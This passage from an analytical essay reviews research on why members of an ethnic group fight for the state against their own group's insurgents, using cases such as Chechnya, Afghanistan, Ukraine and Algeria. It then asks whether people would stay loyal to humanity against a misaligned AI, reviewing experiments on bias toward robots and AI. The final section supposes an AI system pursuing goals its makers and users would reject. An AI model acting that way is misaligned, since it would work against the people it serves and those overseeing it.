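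Villagers' attitudes seem to have been related to actions. Lyall, Blair and Imai (2014) report that these attitudes were an important predictor of later insurgent attacks. Attitudes were difficult to change with ordinary aid. *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?* (Lyall, Zhou and Imai, 2020) reports a randomised trial with 2,597 young people in Kandahar, in which job training on its own modestly improved their livelihoods and had little effect on which side they supported.

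However, the comparison between the Taliban and ISAF can't isolate the effect of ethnicity. ISAF's soldiers were foreign, mostly not Muslim, and occupying the country. A Pashtun might have resented them for any of these reasons and felt differently about an Afghan from another ethnic group.

### Whom villagers would tell

A second survey, in late 2011, came closer to isolating the effect of ethnicity. Lyall, Shiraito and Imai (2015), in *Coethnic Bias and Wartime Informing*, questioned 2,700 Pashtun and Tajik men in 100 villages about Guardians of Peace, a campaign that asked Afghans to report insurgents and illegal militias. ISAF and the Afghan forces promoted it with radio advertisements, billboards and comic books. People could call an anonymous hotline or walk into a base, and they were paid for useful tips.

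Each man heard about the programme from one of three endorsers, chosen at random: an ISAF spokesman, a Pashtun police official or a Tajik police official. Interviewers then asked whether he would call the number, whether he believed calls would stay anonymous and whether he would report suspicious activity at a police post. The two police officials belonged to the same force and made the same request, so a difference in how the men responded to them should come from the officials' ethnicity.

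Tajiks supported the programme much more when a Tajik official endorsed it than when a Pashtun official did, and the Pashtun official's endorsement raised their support only slightly above the level for the ISAF spokesman. Among Tajiks who had suffered harm in the war, the estimated chance of informing was about 5 per cent with a Pashtun endorser and 20 per cent with a Tajik one. Pashtuns also preferred an official from their own group, but only modestly. Both groups liked the programme least when ISAF endorsed it, although Tajiks had more reason than most Afghans to want the Taliban beaten.

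The preference for coethnics remained after the researchers adjusted for wealth, education, nearby fighting and who controlled the village. Men whom ISAF had harmed did not clearly differ from other men in how much they favoured coethnics. People in villages that had received grants from Afghanistan's largest aid programme, typically $60,000 each, were no more willing to inform than people in villages without them.

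The weaker preference among Pashtuns is therefore the best clue to what limits ethnic preference. Lyall and colleagues suggest three reasons for it. Pashtuns are the larger group and may have less to fear from others. Many Tajiks remembered Taliban violence against them when the Taliban ruled from 1996 to 2001. Pashtuns also have strong tribal loyalties that cut across their ethnic loyalty. The survey could not separate these explanations because it covered only two groups, which differ in all three respects.

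Kalyvas's theory predicts that villagers under Taliban control will be less willing to inform, but in this survey they were not. With only 100 villages, though, the survey could have missed a moderate effect. Control did affect how likely men thought the Taliban were to retaliate, which is the mechanism Kalyvas proposes. Men also risked nothing by saying what they would do, whereas they could be killed for calling the hotline. One would therefore expect control to matter most for actual tips, but those records are secret. In any case, the median Pashtun said he would not inform, and the median Tajik said he was unlikely to.

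The experiment varied who would receive the information, not whom it was about. A Pashtun who would rather talk to a Pashtun policeman may still be offering to inform on Pashtun insurgents. The preference for talking to coethnics can therefore help a government that recruits from the rebels' group, much as Chechen soldiers' ties to other Chechens made their sweeps more effective in Lyall's earlier study. It protects rebels mainly when everyone on the government's side is from another group.

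### Fighting for Kyiv in eastern Ukraine

In April 2014 pro-Russian separatists, backed by Russia, began fighting the Ukrainian government in the Donbas, the country's industrial east. Ukraine's army was badly organised, so volunteer battalions did much of the early fighting. Some of their members were ethnic Russians or native Russian speakers, the groups the separatists claimed to be protecting.

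Huseyn Aliyev's 2019 article about the war in eastern Ukraine developed his idea of ethnic responsibility, which treats loyalty to the group's values as a reason to fight coethnics. Material explanations instead treat ethnic feeling as an obstacle that money or fear must overcome. Aliyev has done ethnographic fieldwork among active and former combatants in Ukraine since 2015, according to the University of Glasgow's *From Russia with War*. If he is right, we could not infer which side someone took from a strong attachment to being Russian, since it could lead one man to join the separatists and his cousin to join a Ukrainian battalion. Voller, drawing on Aliyev and Staniland, adds that defection matters most where the rebels' own group is already divided over the path the conflict has taken.

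The idea is plausible but hard to test with fighters' own accounts. A man who joined for the salary, or because his friends did, has good reason to describe his choice later as a duty, and he may come to believe it. A researcher would have to show that the volunteers held these beliefs before they enlisted and that similar people who stayed home did not. Even then, the belief might explain only which side a man chose once he had decided to fight.

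Chinchilla and Driscoll (2021), in *Side-Switching as State-Building*, explain the same militias without reference to identity. Their formal model assumes that commanders care only about what they can get. Each commander first decides whether to support the state or loot it. If too few support it, the state fails and they fight over what is left. If enough do, Western donors send aid, and officials use it to buy the commanders' loyalty with salaried jobs in the security services.

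Suppose there are 50 commanders, and the state survives if 35 support it. The state is worth 100 units without aid and 200 with it, and fighting costs each commander 1 unit. A commander who stays out at the start gets an equal share of the smaller state minus the cost of fighting (100/50 − 1 = 1). One who joins and later helps to loot the richer state could get 3 (200/50 − 1). Officials therefore offer 3 units each to exactly 35 commanders, enough to keep them loyal, and take the other 95 units themselves. The remaining 15 commanders stay outside with 1 unit each, perhaps under Russian protection. Those inside then have a reason to oppose a peace settlement that would give former separatists a share of the jobs.

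The model shows that Russian-speaking commanders could have sided with Kyiv for purely material reasons, but not that they did, because it assumes the motive. It also fits commanders better than ordinary volunteers, many of whom enlisted in the spring and summer of 2014, before anyone knew whether there would be jobs to share out. Chinchilla and Driscoll surveyed 64 battalion members, too few to settle how common each motive was.

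### Who counts as Russian

It is unclear how many of these men were ethnic defectors. In the 2001 census, Ukraine's last, 38 per cent of people in the Donetsk region gave their nationality as Russian, but 75 per cent gave Russian as their native language. At least a third of the population therefore considered themselves Ukrainian and had grown up speaking Russian. Many families were mixed, and a person with one Russian and one Ukrainian parent could reasonably have given either nationality.

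The separatists claimed to speak for Russians, for Russian speakers and for the Donbas as a region. If they represented Russians, an ethnic Ukrainian who spoke Russian and joined a Kyiv battalion was fighting for his own side. If they represented Russian speakers, he was a defector, and if they represented the Donbas, so was anyone from Donetsk who fought for Kyiv. The real defector might have been a man who called himself Ukrainian and joined the separatists. Kalyvas's definition depends on the group people identify with, which war can change. A volunteer who called himself Russian in the 2001 census and Ukrainian in a 2016 interview may have changed groups rather than defected.

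Russian citizens who fight for Ukraine are easier to classify. The Russian Volunteer Corps, which claimed raids into Russia's Belgorod and Bryansk regions in 2023, calls itself part of Ukraine's armed forces. According to the American research institute CEPA, its members define the Russian nation by ethnicity and say they are fighting for the Russian people, a claim Vladimir Putin also makes. They fit Aliyev's description well, but they have joined a foreign army in a war between states rather than taken a side in a civil war at home.

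### Occupied Ukraine since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 put many more Russian-speaking Ukrainians under occupation, and their language predicted poorly whether they would resist or collaborate. Crowds in Kherson, where many people spoke Russian, marched against the Russian army in March. In Melitopol, another largely Russian-speaking city, soldiers abducted the elected mayor, Ivan Fedorov, and installed a local councillor, Halyna Danylchenko, in his place. A former mayor of Kherson, Volodymyr Saldo, became head of the Russian administration in his region.

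Such cases can't show whether people who identified as Russian collaborated more often than others. Ukraine made collaboration a specific crime in March 2022, and prosecutors have opened thousands of cases, but the law covers everything from publicly denying Russia's aggression to taking up arms. The cases also depend on whom the police could investigate, often in towns Ukraine had retaken. Surveys under occupation would be even less reliable than those in Taliban villages, because the authorities punish dissent and an interviewer might be working for them.

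Much everyday cooperation probably has little to do with identity. Residents have needed Russian passports to keep their pensions, medical care and property, and the separatist authorities in Donetsk and Luhansk conscripted local men in large numbers in 2022. Kalyvas's argument about control predicts that most people in this position will comply, whatever they think of Russia. It is much less useful for predicting who will volunteer for office, as Saldo did. Loyalties and ambitions formed before the war may matter more in that decision.

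### How a real bias leaves room for defection

The Afghan surveys support Kaufmann's view that people in ethnic wars trust their own group more than others, but not his further claim that each side can recruit only from its own group. There can be many exceptions to an average. Even in the provinces in the first survey, the heart of the insurgency, 42 of the 204 villages leaned towards ISAF, though few leaned strongly.

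Suppose a district has 20,000 men who respond as the Tajik victims of violence did. If the police official comes from their own group, 20 per cent of them, or 4,000, might inform. If he comes from the other group, only 5 per cent, or 1,000, might. The police lose three quarters of their possible informers because of this bias. But if only one in ten of the remaining 1,000 ever calls, the police still have 100 informers, and the Vietcong were content with one or two in a hamlet.

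Armed service requires more people and more commitment, but still only a small share of an ethnic group. In Lebanon, only about 3 per cent of the population ever belonged to any militia. A government that can recruit 2 or 3 per cent of the rebels' ethnic group may have as many fighters from that group as the rebels do, while most of the group stays at home and dislikes the government as much as ever.

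The bias probably matters most at the beginning, because the first Pashtun policeman in a village has to work for outsiders and ask his neighbours to trust them. Once he is there, villagers who want to inform can talk to a fellow Pashtun.

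## What the cases share and where they differ

Researchers have counted armed groups that change sides and militias that fight for governments, but no data set counts ethnic defectors. *Capturing group alignments* (2020) introduces data on all major armed groups between 1989 and 2007 and finds that more than 25 per cent of them changed their alignment with the state. That figure counts organisations regardless of size, and it includes militias that turned against the government as well as rebels who joined it. Some of the changes may not involve fighting former comrades, because the data have a separate category for groups with no relationship to the government.

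Otto (2018), in *The Grass Is Always Greener?*, used data from the same years to study which groups switch sides. She expected more switching where many groups fought on the same side and where the state was weak. She also expected groups formed through an earlier split to switch more easily, because their members are more united. She found that both motive and capacity mattered. Neither data set was designed to show how many switches crossed ethnic lines.

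There is more information about pro-government militias. *Pro-Government Militias Database Version 2.1 Codebook* (Carey and Mitchell, 2022) describes a database of over 500 militias that existed between 1981 and 2014, in peacetime as well as in war. Citing an earlier version, which Carey and Mitchell built with Will Lowe, Voller reports that governments in 61 countries used militias in civil wars between 1982 and 2007. *The Composition of the Security Sector and the Duration of Counterinsurgency Campaigns* (Carey, Mitchell and Scharpf, 2016) found militias in 86 per cent of the months of counterinsurgency war between 1981 and 2005.

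Many of these militias came from the rebels' ethnic rivals, like the Arab Janjaweed in Darfur. In *Ethnicity and conflict severity*, Aliyev and Souleimanov (2019) studied 84 conflicts with militias between 1989 and 2014, 58 of them ethnic, and divided the militias into those recruited from the rebels' own ethnic group and all others. Because they were studying how deadly the wars were, they don't report how many conflicts had a militia from the rebels' group, only that fewer than 8 per cent of cases had both types. The term "co-ethnic militia" can mislead readers who look for the missing number elsewhere, because Abbs, Clayton and Thomson (2020), in *The Ties That Bind*, use it for a militia drawn from the rulers' ethnic group rather than the rebels'.

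Even a full count of militias would miss many defectors. Aliyev and Souleimanov class Ukraine's volunteer battalions as recruited regardless of ethnicity, so an ethnic Russian who joined one would not be counted as a defector. A Kurd in the regular Turkish army would not be counted either.

The most useful measure for judging Kaufmann's claim would be the share of an ethnic group that fights the group's own rebels, but none of these data sets includes it. Carey and Mitchell record estimates of each militia's size, but not how many people could have joined or how many refused. We can calculate rough shares for a few of the wars. Algeria's 150,000 Muslim auxiliaries were about 1.7 per cent of the country's nine million Muslims. If Lyall's estimate of 20,000 Chechen defectors is right, they were about 2 per cent of roughly a million Chechens. The militias in Gaza have several thousand members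 at most, well under 0.5 per cent of the population. Women, children and old men rarely served, so the shares among men of fighting age were probably about four times as high.

### The cases side by side

The table omits Afghanistan, where the surveys measured willingness to help rather than defection, and eastern Ukraine, where it is unclear who was a defector.

| Case | Who held territory | Insurgents' violence against their own group | Rivalry within the group | What the patron offered | What prevented return | Fate of the defectors |
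|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chechnya | Russia, at least nominally, from 2000 | Attacks on opponents and their families | Sufis and nationalists against jihadists | Safety, pay, posts | Threats to relatives, blood feuds | Came to rule Chechnya |
| Iraq's Sunnis | Contested until American troops moved in | Al-Qaeda killed tribal leaders and recruits | Tribes and nationalists against al-Qaeda | Protection, $300 a month | Very little | Fewer than half got the promised jobs |
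| Kashmir | India, with the countryside contested | Hizbul killed members of rival groups | Smaller factions against Hizbul | Pay, revenge, an end to torture | Hostages, fear of Hizbul | Disarmed, some jailed, many killed |
| Sri Lanka | LTTE in much of the east, then the army by 2007 | LTTE killed rivals and Karuna's officers | East against north | Shelter, later public office | LTTE reprisals | Office for the leaders, later criminal cases |
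| Iraq's Kurds | Government, with rebels in the mountains | Attacks on militia leaders' homes | Tribal feuds | Arms, status, escape from the Iranian front | Very little | Made peace with the Kurdish parties |
| Southern Sudan | Contested | Rebels burned guards' villages | Feuds between southern peoples | Arms, freedom to raid | Very little | Left to the former rebels in 1972 |
| Turkey | Army, with the PKK in the mountains | PKK killed thousands of suspected defectors | Local feuds | Wages, permission to stay in the village | Fear of the PKK | Still employed |
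| Kenya | Contested, then Britain from 1954 | Mau Mau killed loyalists | Loyalists against oath-takers | Little at first, later land and jobs | Growing British control | Kept land and influence |
| Algeria | Mostly France by the late 1950s | FLN killed rivals and their supporters | FLN against the Algerian National Movement | Daily wages, promises to stay | Officers exposed them publicly | Probably tens of thousands killed |
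| Gaza | Israel holds over half, Hamas the rest | Hamas tortured and killed opponents | Fatah and some clans against Hamas | Arms, air cover, a base | Hamas would kill them | Dependent on Israeli troops |

In all ten wars, the insurgents used violence against members of their own group, and the group had quarrels that a patron could exploit, so neither fact can explain why Algeria produced so many more defectors than Gaza. The defectors' fates differed more than anything else, but most defectors could not have foreseen theirs when they joined.

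### Testing the four explanations

Kalyvas's argument about territorial control explains well where defection lasts, as in Anbar once American troops had moved in, Kenya from mid-1954 and the Israeli-held part of Gaza. It explains Karuna's defection poorly, because he broke with the LTTE in districts he controlled himself, and his men went to the army only after losing those districts. The argument also cannot explain individual choices, because everyone in a village lives under the same control but only some take up arms.

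Staniland's explanation, that killing among insurgents drives defection, accounts better for when defection happens. It fits Anbar, Kashmir and the flight of Karuna's men to the army. Otto's results, which cover many more groups, give it some support, since several groups on one side have more chances to become rivals. But rivalry may not have to become deadly before a group switches. Seymour, in *Why Factions Switch Sides in Civil Wars*, concludes from Sudan that groups in weak states defect for material gain or to get military help in local struggles.

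Turkey is the hardest case for Staniland's theory to explain, because most village guards were not insurgents fleeing a rival faction. The same is true of most of the Kikuyu Home Guard and many harkis. Staniland set out to explain why insurgent factions change sides, so these cases fall outside the theory's scope rather than disprove it. Still, the theory does not cover most of the people in several of the largest forces in the table.

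Voller's explanation, that states create defection because they want it, was developed to explain such village militias. Peić (2013), in *Civilian Defense Forces, Tribal Groups, and Counterinsurgency Outcomes*, adds a reason why states recruit more easily in some places than in others. In his formal model, governments hold back from arming villagers mainly because they fear that the weapons will reach the rebels. A village with a feuding neighbour is safer to arm, because if the government caught it helping the rebels, it would lose its place in the militia and with it an advantage over the neighbour. Peić tested this on 100 provinces in Turkey and the Philippines, and found about twice as many militiamen in provinces with large tribal populations as in those with none. Blood feuds thus seem to have helped Turkey recruit, while Chechnya's authorities started new feuds to keep their recruits.

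State demand for defectors does not explain the Sri Lankan case well, because the government ignored Karuna's offers in 2004 and let the LTTE defeat him. Gaza poses a different problem for Voller's argument, since Israel wants defectors but has found few. The Pro-Government Militias project, which maintains Carey and Mitchell's database, also reports that militias created by governments are mostly local or made up of current and former security personnel, while those that form without the government recruit mainly along ethnic or religious lines. This seems to contradict Voller. However, the project's codebook defines a militia as local if its members serve in their home communities, so a Kurdish village guard unit could count as local even if officials had created it to divide the Kurds.

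Belief has the least supporting evidence, though it fits Akhmad Kadyrov and the devout Christians who refused the Mau Mau oath. The best test comes from Colombia, where the war was not ethnic. *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors* reports a survey of former combatants in which those who had joined for ideological reasons were less likely to defect overall, but more likely to switch sides or demobilise when their group departed from its own principles. This is close to Aliyev's idea of ethnic responsibility. But belief can't explain the Kashmiris who changed sides under torture, or the Iraqi Kurds who took the government's weapons and passed them to the rebels.

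Control and state demand look like conditions for large-scale defection, because no force in the table survived for long without a willing, nearby patron. Killings, feuds and beliefs then help determine who joins and when. Shared ethnicity does not rule out any particular partner. Similarly, Christia's *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* found that no alliance was impossible in wars with many armed groups.

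### Ethnic insurgencies with little defection

All ten wars are in the table because people defected in them, so a common feature of insurgencies could easily be mistaken for a cause of defection. Suppose rebels killed some of their own people in each of 50 ethnic insurgencies, but large-scale defection followed in only ten. A researcher who studied just those ten would find rebel killings every time and might conclude that they cause defection, although the other 40 wars had the killings without large-scale defection. Looking at wars where few people defected would help avoid this mistake.

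Eritrea, which fought for independence from Ethiopia from 1961 to 1991, is a partial example. Its two main rebel movements, the Eritrean Liberation Front and the Eritrean People's Liberation Front, fought each other in the early 1970s and again in 1980 and 1981. Staniland's theory suggests that the loser would seek Ethiopia's protection, but when the People's Liberation Front won, most of its rival's fighters retreated into Sudan.

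Ethiopia once had more Eritrean help. In the 1960s it recruited commandos largely from the Christian highlands to fight a rebellion that was then mostly Muslim. After a military junta took power in 1974, its soldiers killed many Eritrean civilians, Christians among them, and large numbers of Eritrean police and commandos went over to the rebels. So the losers of 1981 had little reason to think that the Ethiopian army would protect them, and they had a foreign refuge, which the Ikhwan in Kashmir lacked. This supports Staniland's condition that the state must be willing to shelter defectors. Eritrea is an imperfect comparison, though, because its people belong to several ethnic groups and the rebels claimed to represent a nation that included them all.

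An explanation based on control fits Northern Ireland less well. From about 1970 the Provisional IRA, whose supporters came from the Catholic minority, fought to end British rule. Britain controlled nearly all of the territory and offered steady pay in the Ulster Defence Regiment, a local force it founded in 1970. About 18 per cent of the regiment's first recruits were Catholics, but the share fell to around 3 per cent within a few years. The IRA killed Catholic members, and in 1971 the government began imprisoning suspects without trial, nearly all of them Catholics at first.

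The regiment was also overwhelmingly Protestant. A Kurd could join the village guards alongside his relatives, while a Catholic in this regiment served among members of the rival community, some of whom had links to Protestant paramilitaries. Catholics may have been more willing to serve in a force of their own, but Britain never created one. Many Catholics did inform on the IRA in secret. Northern Ireland therefore had little ethnic defection by Kalyvas's 2008 definition, but quite a lot by the broader one he used in 2006.

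Two wars are too few to rank the explanations. But in both, the state's treatment of the rebels' group seems to have reduced the number of people willing to serve the state, including some who had already been serving it. This effect is easy to miss in Chechnya or Algeria, where the state was just as brutal and still recruited thousands of men.

### Whether these militias help governments win

Peić also produced the best-known estimate of what such militias achieve. He studied 86 insurgencies that began and ended between 1945 and 2006. In 33 of them, the government armed local civilians to defend their own areas. In a simple comparison, governments with these forces won about as often as governments without them (48.5 per cent against 47.2 per cent), but they lost less often (18.2 per cent against 37.7 per cent) and had more draws.

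He then used a statistical model that allows for the size of both sides' forces, foreign support for the rebels, foreign occupation and several other conditions. For a government that is not an occupier, facing rebels with no outside help, the estimated chance of victory rises from 54.3 per cent without the militias to 82.8 per cent with them. This relative increase is the source of Peić's often-cited claim that the militias make victory 53 per cent more likely. Aliyev and Souleimanov cite it as a 53 per cent likelihood of success, which would be slightly below the 54.3 per cent estimated without militias.

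Peić argues that the militias appeared in harder wars. The median war with them lasted 141 months and killed 30,000 combatants, compared with 59 months and 8,600 deaths in the wars without them. This is his response to the objection that governments may raise militias where they are already winning, since villagers are readier to join the stronger side. He could date the militias' creation in 16 of the 33 wars, and they first appeared near the end in only one of those, Indonesia's war against the Darul Islam movement.

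This answers the simplest version of the objection, but the long wars raise another problem. A government that survives for ten years has more time to organise a militia than one that loses within a year or two, so militias could be more common among governments that avoided defeat even if the militias did nothing to prevent it. Peić's result also depends partly on how he classified the outcomes. When he repeated the analysis on a second list of 131 wars, the effect was not statistically significant until he corrected 17 of that list's outcomes.

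Carey and colleagues found something similar for 1981 to 2005. Governments with officially recognised militias avoided defeat in 85 per cent of the wars that ended, compared with 55 per cent for governments without them. The researchers combined wins with draws and described both as wins. Peić's raw figures, combined in the same way, are fairly close, at 82 and 62 per cent. Carey and colleagues also found that wars with recognised militias were less likely to end in any given month, perhaps because the militiamen had reasons to obstruct a peace deal. Militias with only informal links to the government had no clear effect on the length or outcome of the wars.

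Their later analysis, which covers 1950 to 2005, contradicts Peić more directly. According to a summary on Sabine Carey's website, *Fully updated review article on pro-government militias and conflict*, local militias neither shortened counterinsurgency wars nor made a government victory more likely. The evidence that militias help governments avoid losing is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help them win.

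None of these studies isolates ethnic defectors. The forces in Peić's study include Peruvian peasants who fought the Shining Path, and both Malay and Chinese villagers whom Britain armed against a mainly Chinese insurgency in Malaya. Lyall's comparison of sweeps in Chechnya is still the best evidence that recruits from the rebels' own ethnic group are especially effective.

There is slightly more evidence on how such militias affect the violence. Aliyev and Souleimanov found that militias from outside the rebels' group were associated with a risk about 70 per cent higher that a conflict would reach roughly 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Militias from the rebels' own group had no significant effect. These militias targeted civilians less often, in 34 per cent of cases compared with 51 per cent for other militias. But in the same wars government forces targeted civilians more often, in 68 per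 cent of cases compared with 41 per cent. Militiamen may have been reluctant to attack their own people, or the soldiers may have done more of the killing themselves.

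## Do people treat humanity as a group when the other side is a machine?

Shared ethnicity did not stop people from joining their group's enemies, but shared humanity might be a stronger bond if the enemy were a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. The shared-humanity boundary is the supposed line between all humans, who would be loyal to each other, and any AI that acts against them. No war has tested whether people would respect it, but psychologists and economists have studied how people treat machines as teammates, opponents and trading partners.

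Much of this research builds on in-group favouritism, the tendency to treat members of one's own group better than outsiders. In the early 1970s, Henri Tajfel and other psychologists showed that even strangers sorted into groups by a coin toss favoured their own group.

### Robots as a common outsider

The main evidence that machines can bring people together is Jackson, Castelo and Gray's (2020) *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* They reasoned that differences of race or religion look smaller next to the difference between a human and a robot, and tested this in six studies with 3,312 participants in total.

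In one study, 729 people imagined being the treasurer of a future community and divided $3,000 in hypothetical bonuses among its workers. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than White workers. When some of the workers were robots, the gap was $1.29. The gap was small even without robots, since an equal split would have given each worker $100.

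In another study, 599 people rated members of other races, religions, nationalities and sexual orientations as possible in-laws, doctors or military commanders. People who also rated a humanoid robot for these roles scored the human groups about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale. This may partly be an effect of comparison, since someone who has just rated a robot as a possible in-law may give an immigrant a higher score without feeling any closer to immigrants.

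Across all six studies, the average effect was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. If we picked at random one person who had been thinking about robots and one who had not, the first would be less prejudiced about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if thinking about robots made no difference.

In the fifth study, people who wrote a short essay about robot workers then sorted about one more of twelve human groups into the same category as themselves than people who wrote about their breakfast or a time they felt anxious. But they were no less prejudiced overall. Jackson and colleagues suspect that the sorting task distracted them, and a sixth study with a simpler measure did find less prejudice. No independent team seems to have published a replication.

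In their own data from 37 countries, however, prejudice increased more in the countries that automated fastest, partly because unemployment rose. They suggest that robots unite people who see them as a separate kind of being, but divide people who see them as an economic change that makes jobs scarce. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it to reconcile results they already had.

A machine's abilities may matter too. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes experiments in which people watched a robot that danced and seemed to have emotions. Afterwards, they saw other humans as less human if the robot's abilities were close to a human's, but as more human if its abilities were superhuman. If this holds outside the laboratory, an obviously superhuman AI might strengthen people's sense of common humanity, while a chatbot that talks like a friend might weaken it.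 But people may still treat a machine as an outsider even when it closely resembles a human. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) found in six experiments that people denied humanlike capabilities even to robots that seemed indistinguishable from humans, because they wanted to favour their own species.

People may also resent a machine less than a human rival. The British Psychological Society reports that people rated losing a job to a robot as less threatening to their identity than losing it to another person.

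### Identification with all humanity

Some people seem to feel loyal to humanity without being reminded of robots. The psychologist Sam McFarland and his colleagues developed the Identification With All Humanity scale to measure this. Respondents answer nine questions, such as how close they feel to a group, once each for their community, their country and people all over the world. The scale has no agreed cut-off for a high score, so we can't use it to count how many people identify strongly with humanity.

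Hamer and McFarland (2023), in *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity*, report that people who score higher on identification with all humanity tend to be more concerned about global problems and more committed to human rights and helping others. Higher scores also go with at least one form of self-sacrifice, kidney donation. Marsh (2023), in *Identification with All of Humanity (IWAH) Predicts Extraordinary Altruism*, compared 27 altruistic kidney donors with 56 similar people who had not donated. Each additional point on the scale made a person 80 per cent more likely to be one of the donors. But such donations are so rare that almost no one with a high score has made one. Donating may also have changed how the donors saw humanity.

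The evidence closest to wartime loyalty concerns people who rescued Jews during the Holocaust. McFarland, Brown and Webb (2013), in *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct*, cite research suggesting that the quality rescuers most often shared was a sense of belonging to one human family. They acted under an occupying power that punished disobedience with death. But rescuers were a tiny minority, and as with the volunteers in Ukraine, their later accounts may not match their motives at the time.

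They were also protecting people from other people. The scale has no questions about machines, and someone who ignores race and religion when deciding whom to care about might also care about an AI that seemed to suffer.

### Robots on one's own team

In-group favouritism can also work against other humans if the group includes a machine. In *Our Robots, Our Team*, Fraune (2020) put 81 American students into teams of two humans and two robots, which competed against similar teams to guess the prices of goods. After each round, one member of the winning team chose how loud a blast of noise each of the eight players would hear. Each level could go to only one player, so a student could not spare everyone. The levels supposedly ran from 80 to 135 decibels, the volume of a rock band, but no student actually heard more than 100 decibels.

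The students gave softer blasts to their own robots than to the humans on the other team, whether the robots were talking humanoids or wheeled discs that looked like robot vacuum cleaners and only beeped. Within each team, the students favoured humans over robots, but team membership mattered much more than being human.

The students had not mistaken the robots for people. They rated their human opponents' capacity to feel at an average of 5.5 on a seven-point scale, and their own robots' at 3.7. (The article's text has these reversed, apparently by mistake.) They also liked their robots no more than they liked their human opponents. However, the experimenter had told them that the noise was about as unpleasant for robots as for humans, and their ratings suggest that many accepted this. Any student who disbelieved it could have given the robots the loudest blasts without hurting anyone.

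Fraune had found the same pattern in earlier experiments. But a competitive game encourages people to help their teammates, and the students had little to lose because they received course credit whatever happened.

*The Participation Game* (2023) cites a survey in which online gamers similarly said they would rather play with an AI teammate than with an unknown human if the AI could help them win.

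### Machines that share one's culture

People can treat a machine as a member of their group even when it isn't their teammate. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) tested whether a shared culture could have the same effect as being on the same team. They recruited 945 people in the United States and Japan to play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Points became tickets for a $30 lottery.

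The researchers told participants that their partner was either a person or a machine, and showed them a virtual face typical of one of the two countries. In fact, the partner was always a simple program. When the face was from the other country, people cooperated 41 per cent of the time with supposed humans and 34 per cent of the time with supposed machines. When the face was from their own country, they cooperated equally with both. If the face showed joy after both players had cooperated and regret after exploiting the participant, people did not cooperate significantly less with machines, even when the face was from the other country.

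This suggests that a shared culture can matter more than whether a partner is human or a machine, at least when little is at stake. But the original gap was only just statistically significant. When the faces showed no emotion, people tended to cooperate less with humans from their own country than with foreign ones, so the gap may have closed partly because people cooperated less with these humans, not only because they cooperated more with the machines.

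The line people draw between humans and machines may also vary between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States, who could earn up to about $2 each. In one of the games, the first player could take a small safe sum or trust the second player, who could then share a larger sum equally or take even more for themselves and leave the first player with nothing.

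In the United States, 75 per cent of second players repaid a human's trust, but only 34 per cent repaid an AI's. In Japan the figures were 66 and 56 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Self-protection doesn't explain the American result, because those players already knew that the AI had trusted them. Americans who exploited the AI felt little guilt about it, rating their guilt at 0.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, while Japanese participants who did so rated theirs at 2.5.

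This does show Americans treating humans better than machines, but the bias consisted of exploiting the machines for gain, and people who would do that might well accept payment from an AI. The results are also older than the publication date suggests. The researchers collected the Japanese data in 2021 and the American data earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The "AI" merely cooperated as often as human players had.

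### Experiments since chatbots became common

People still treat humans better than AI now that they are familiar with capable AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,234 Americans bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, which could earn them a cash bonus. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. The researchers labelled some players as AI, although all were human. In groups with both labels, the players labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less. They were left out of deals more often, but most of the gap came from getting a smaller share of the deals they joined.

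The gap hardly changed over ten rounds with the same partners. It also did not clearly shrink when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, so the bias can hurt people who let an AI negotiate for them.

In the most relevant result, players labelled human could choose between another human and a supposed AI, and they made 63 per cent of their two-player deals with the human. If labels made no difference, we would expect half. In the other 37 per cent, they joined the supposed AI and left the other human with nothing. Players labelled as AI, who did not know about their label and saw the same choice on their screens, made only 53 per cent of their two-player deals with the human. A deal needs two willing players, so these figures do not measure preference alone. Still, people readily joined a supposed machine at another person's expense, for a few points, when a human partner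 was available.

The bias may disappear when people can't see what each group member chose. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 people in groups of three humans and one computer program. In each round, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the researchers increased by half and shared out equally. Some participants thought the fourth player was human and others knew it was an AI, but all of them saw only the group's total. This difference in belief had no detectable effect on how much people gave, and the results rule out an average effect of more than 5 tokens.

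Only a few experiments have used real language models. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, paid people to play a game in which everyone picks a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. Perfectly rational players would all choose zero. People chose lower numbers against language models than against humans, and more of them chose zero. Those who chose zero said they expected the models to reason well and, to the researchers' surprise, to cooperate. People may therefore be willing to deal with an AI because they think it is capable and reliable, even if they feel no loyalty to it.

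### Attachment to AI companions

Games with strangers can't measure the affection that some people develop for an AI they talk to every day. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice.

Most of these attachments do not seem very strong. In most countries, young people most often rated their AI companionship as medium in quality, though almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated it highly. About 93 per cent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Respondents who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the survey could not show whether loneliness led them to AI or AI made them lonelier.

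Other surveys found similar numbers. In a study of 11 countries, most young people with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Among American adults who use the internet, 27 per cent have significant emotional or social ties to AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026).

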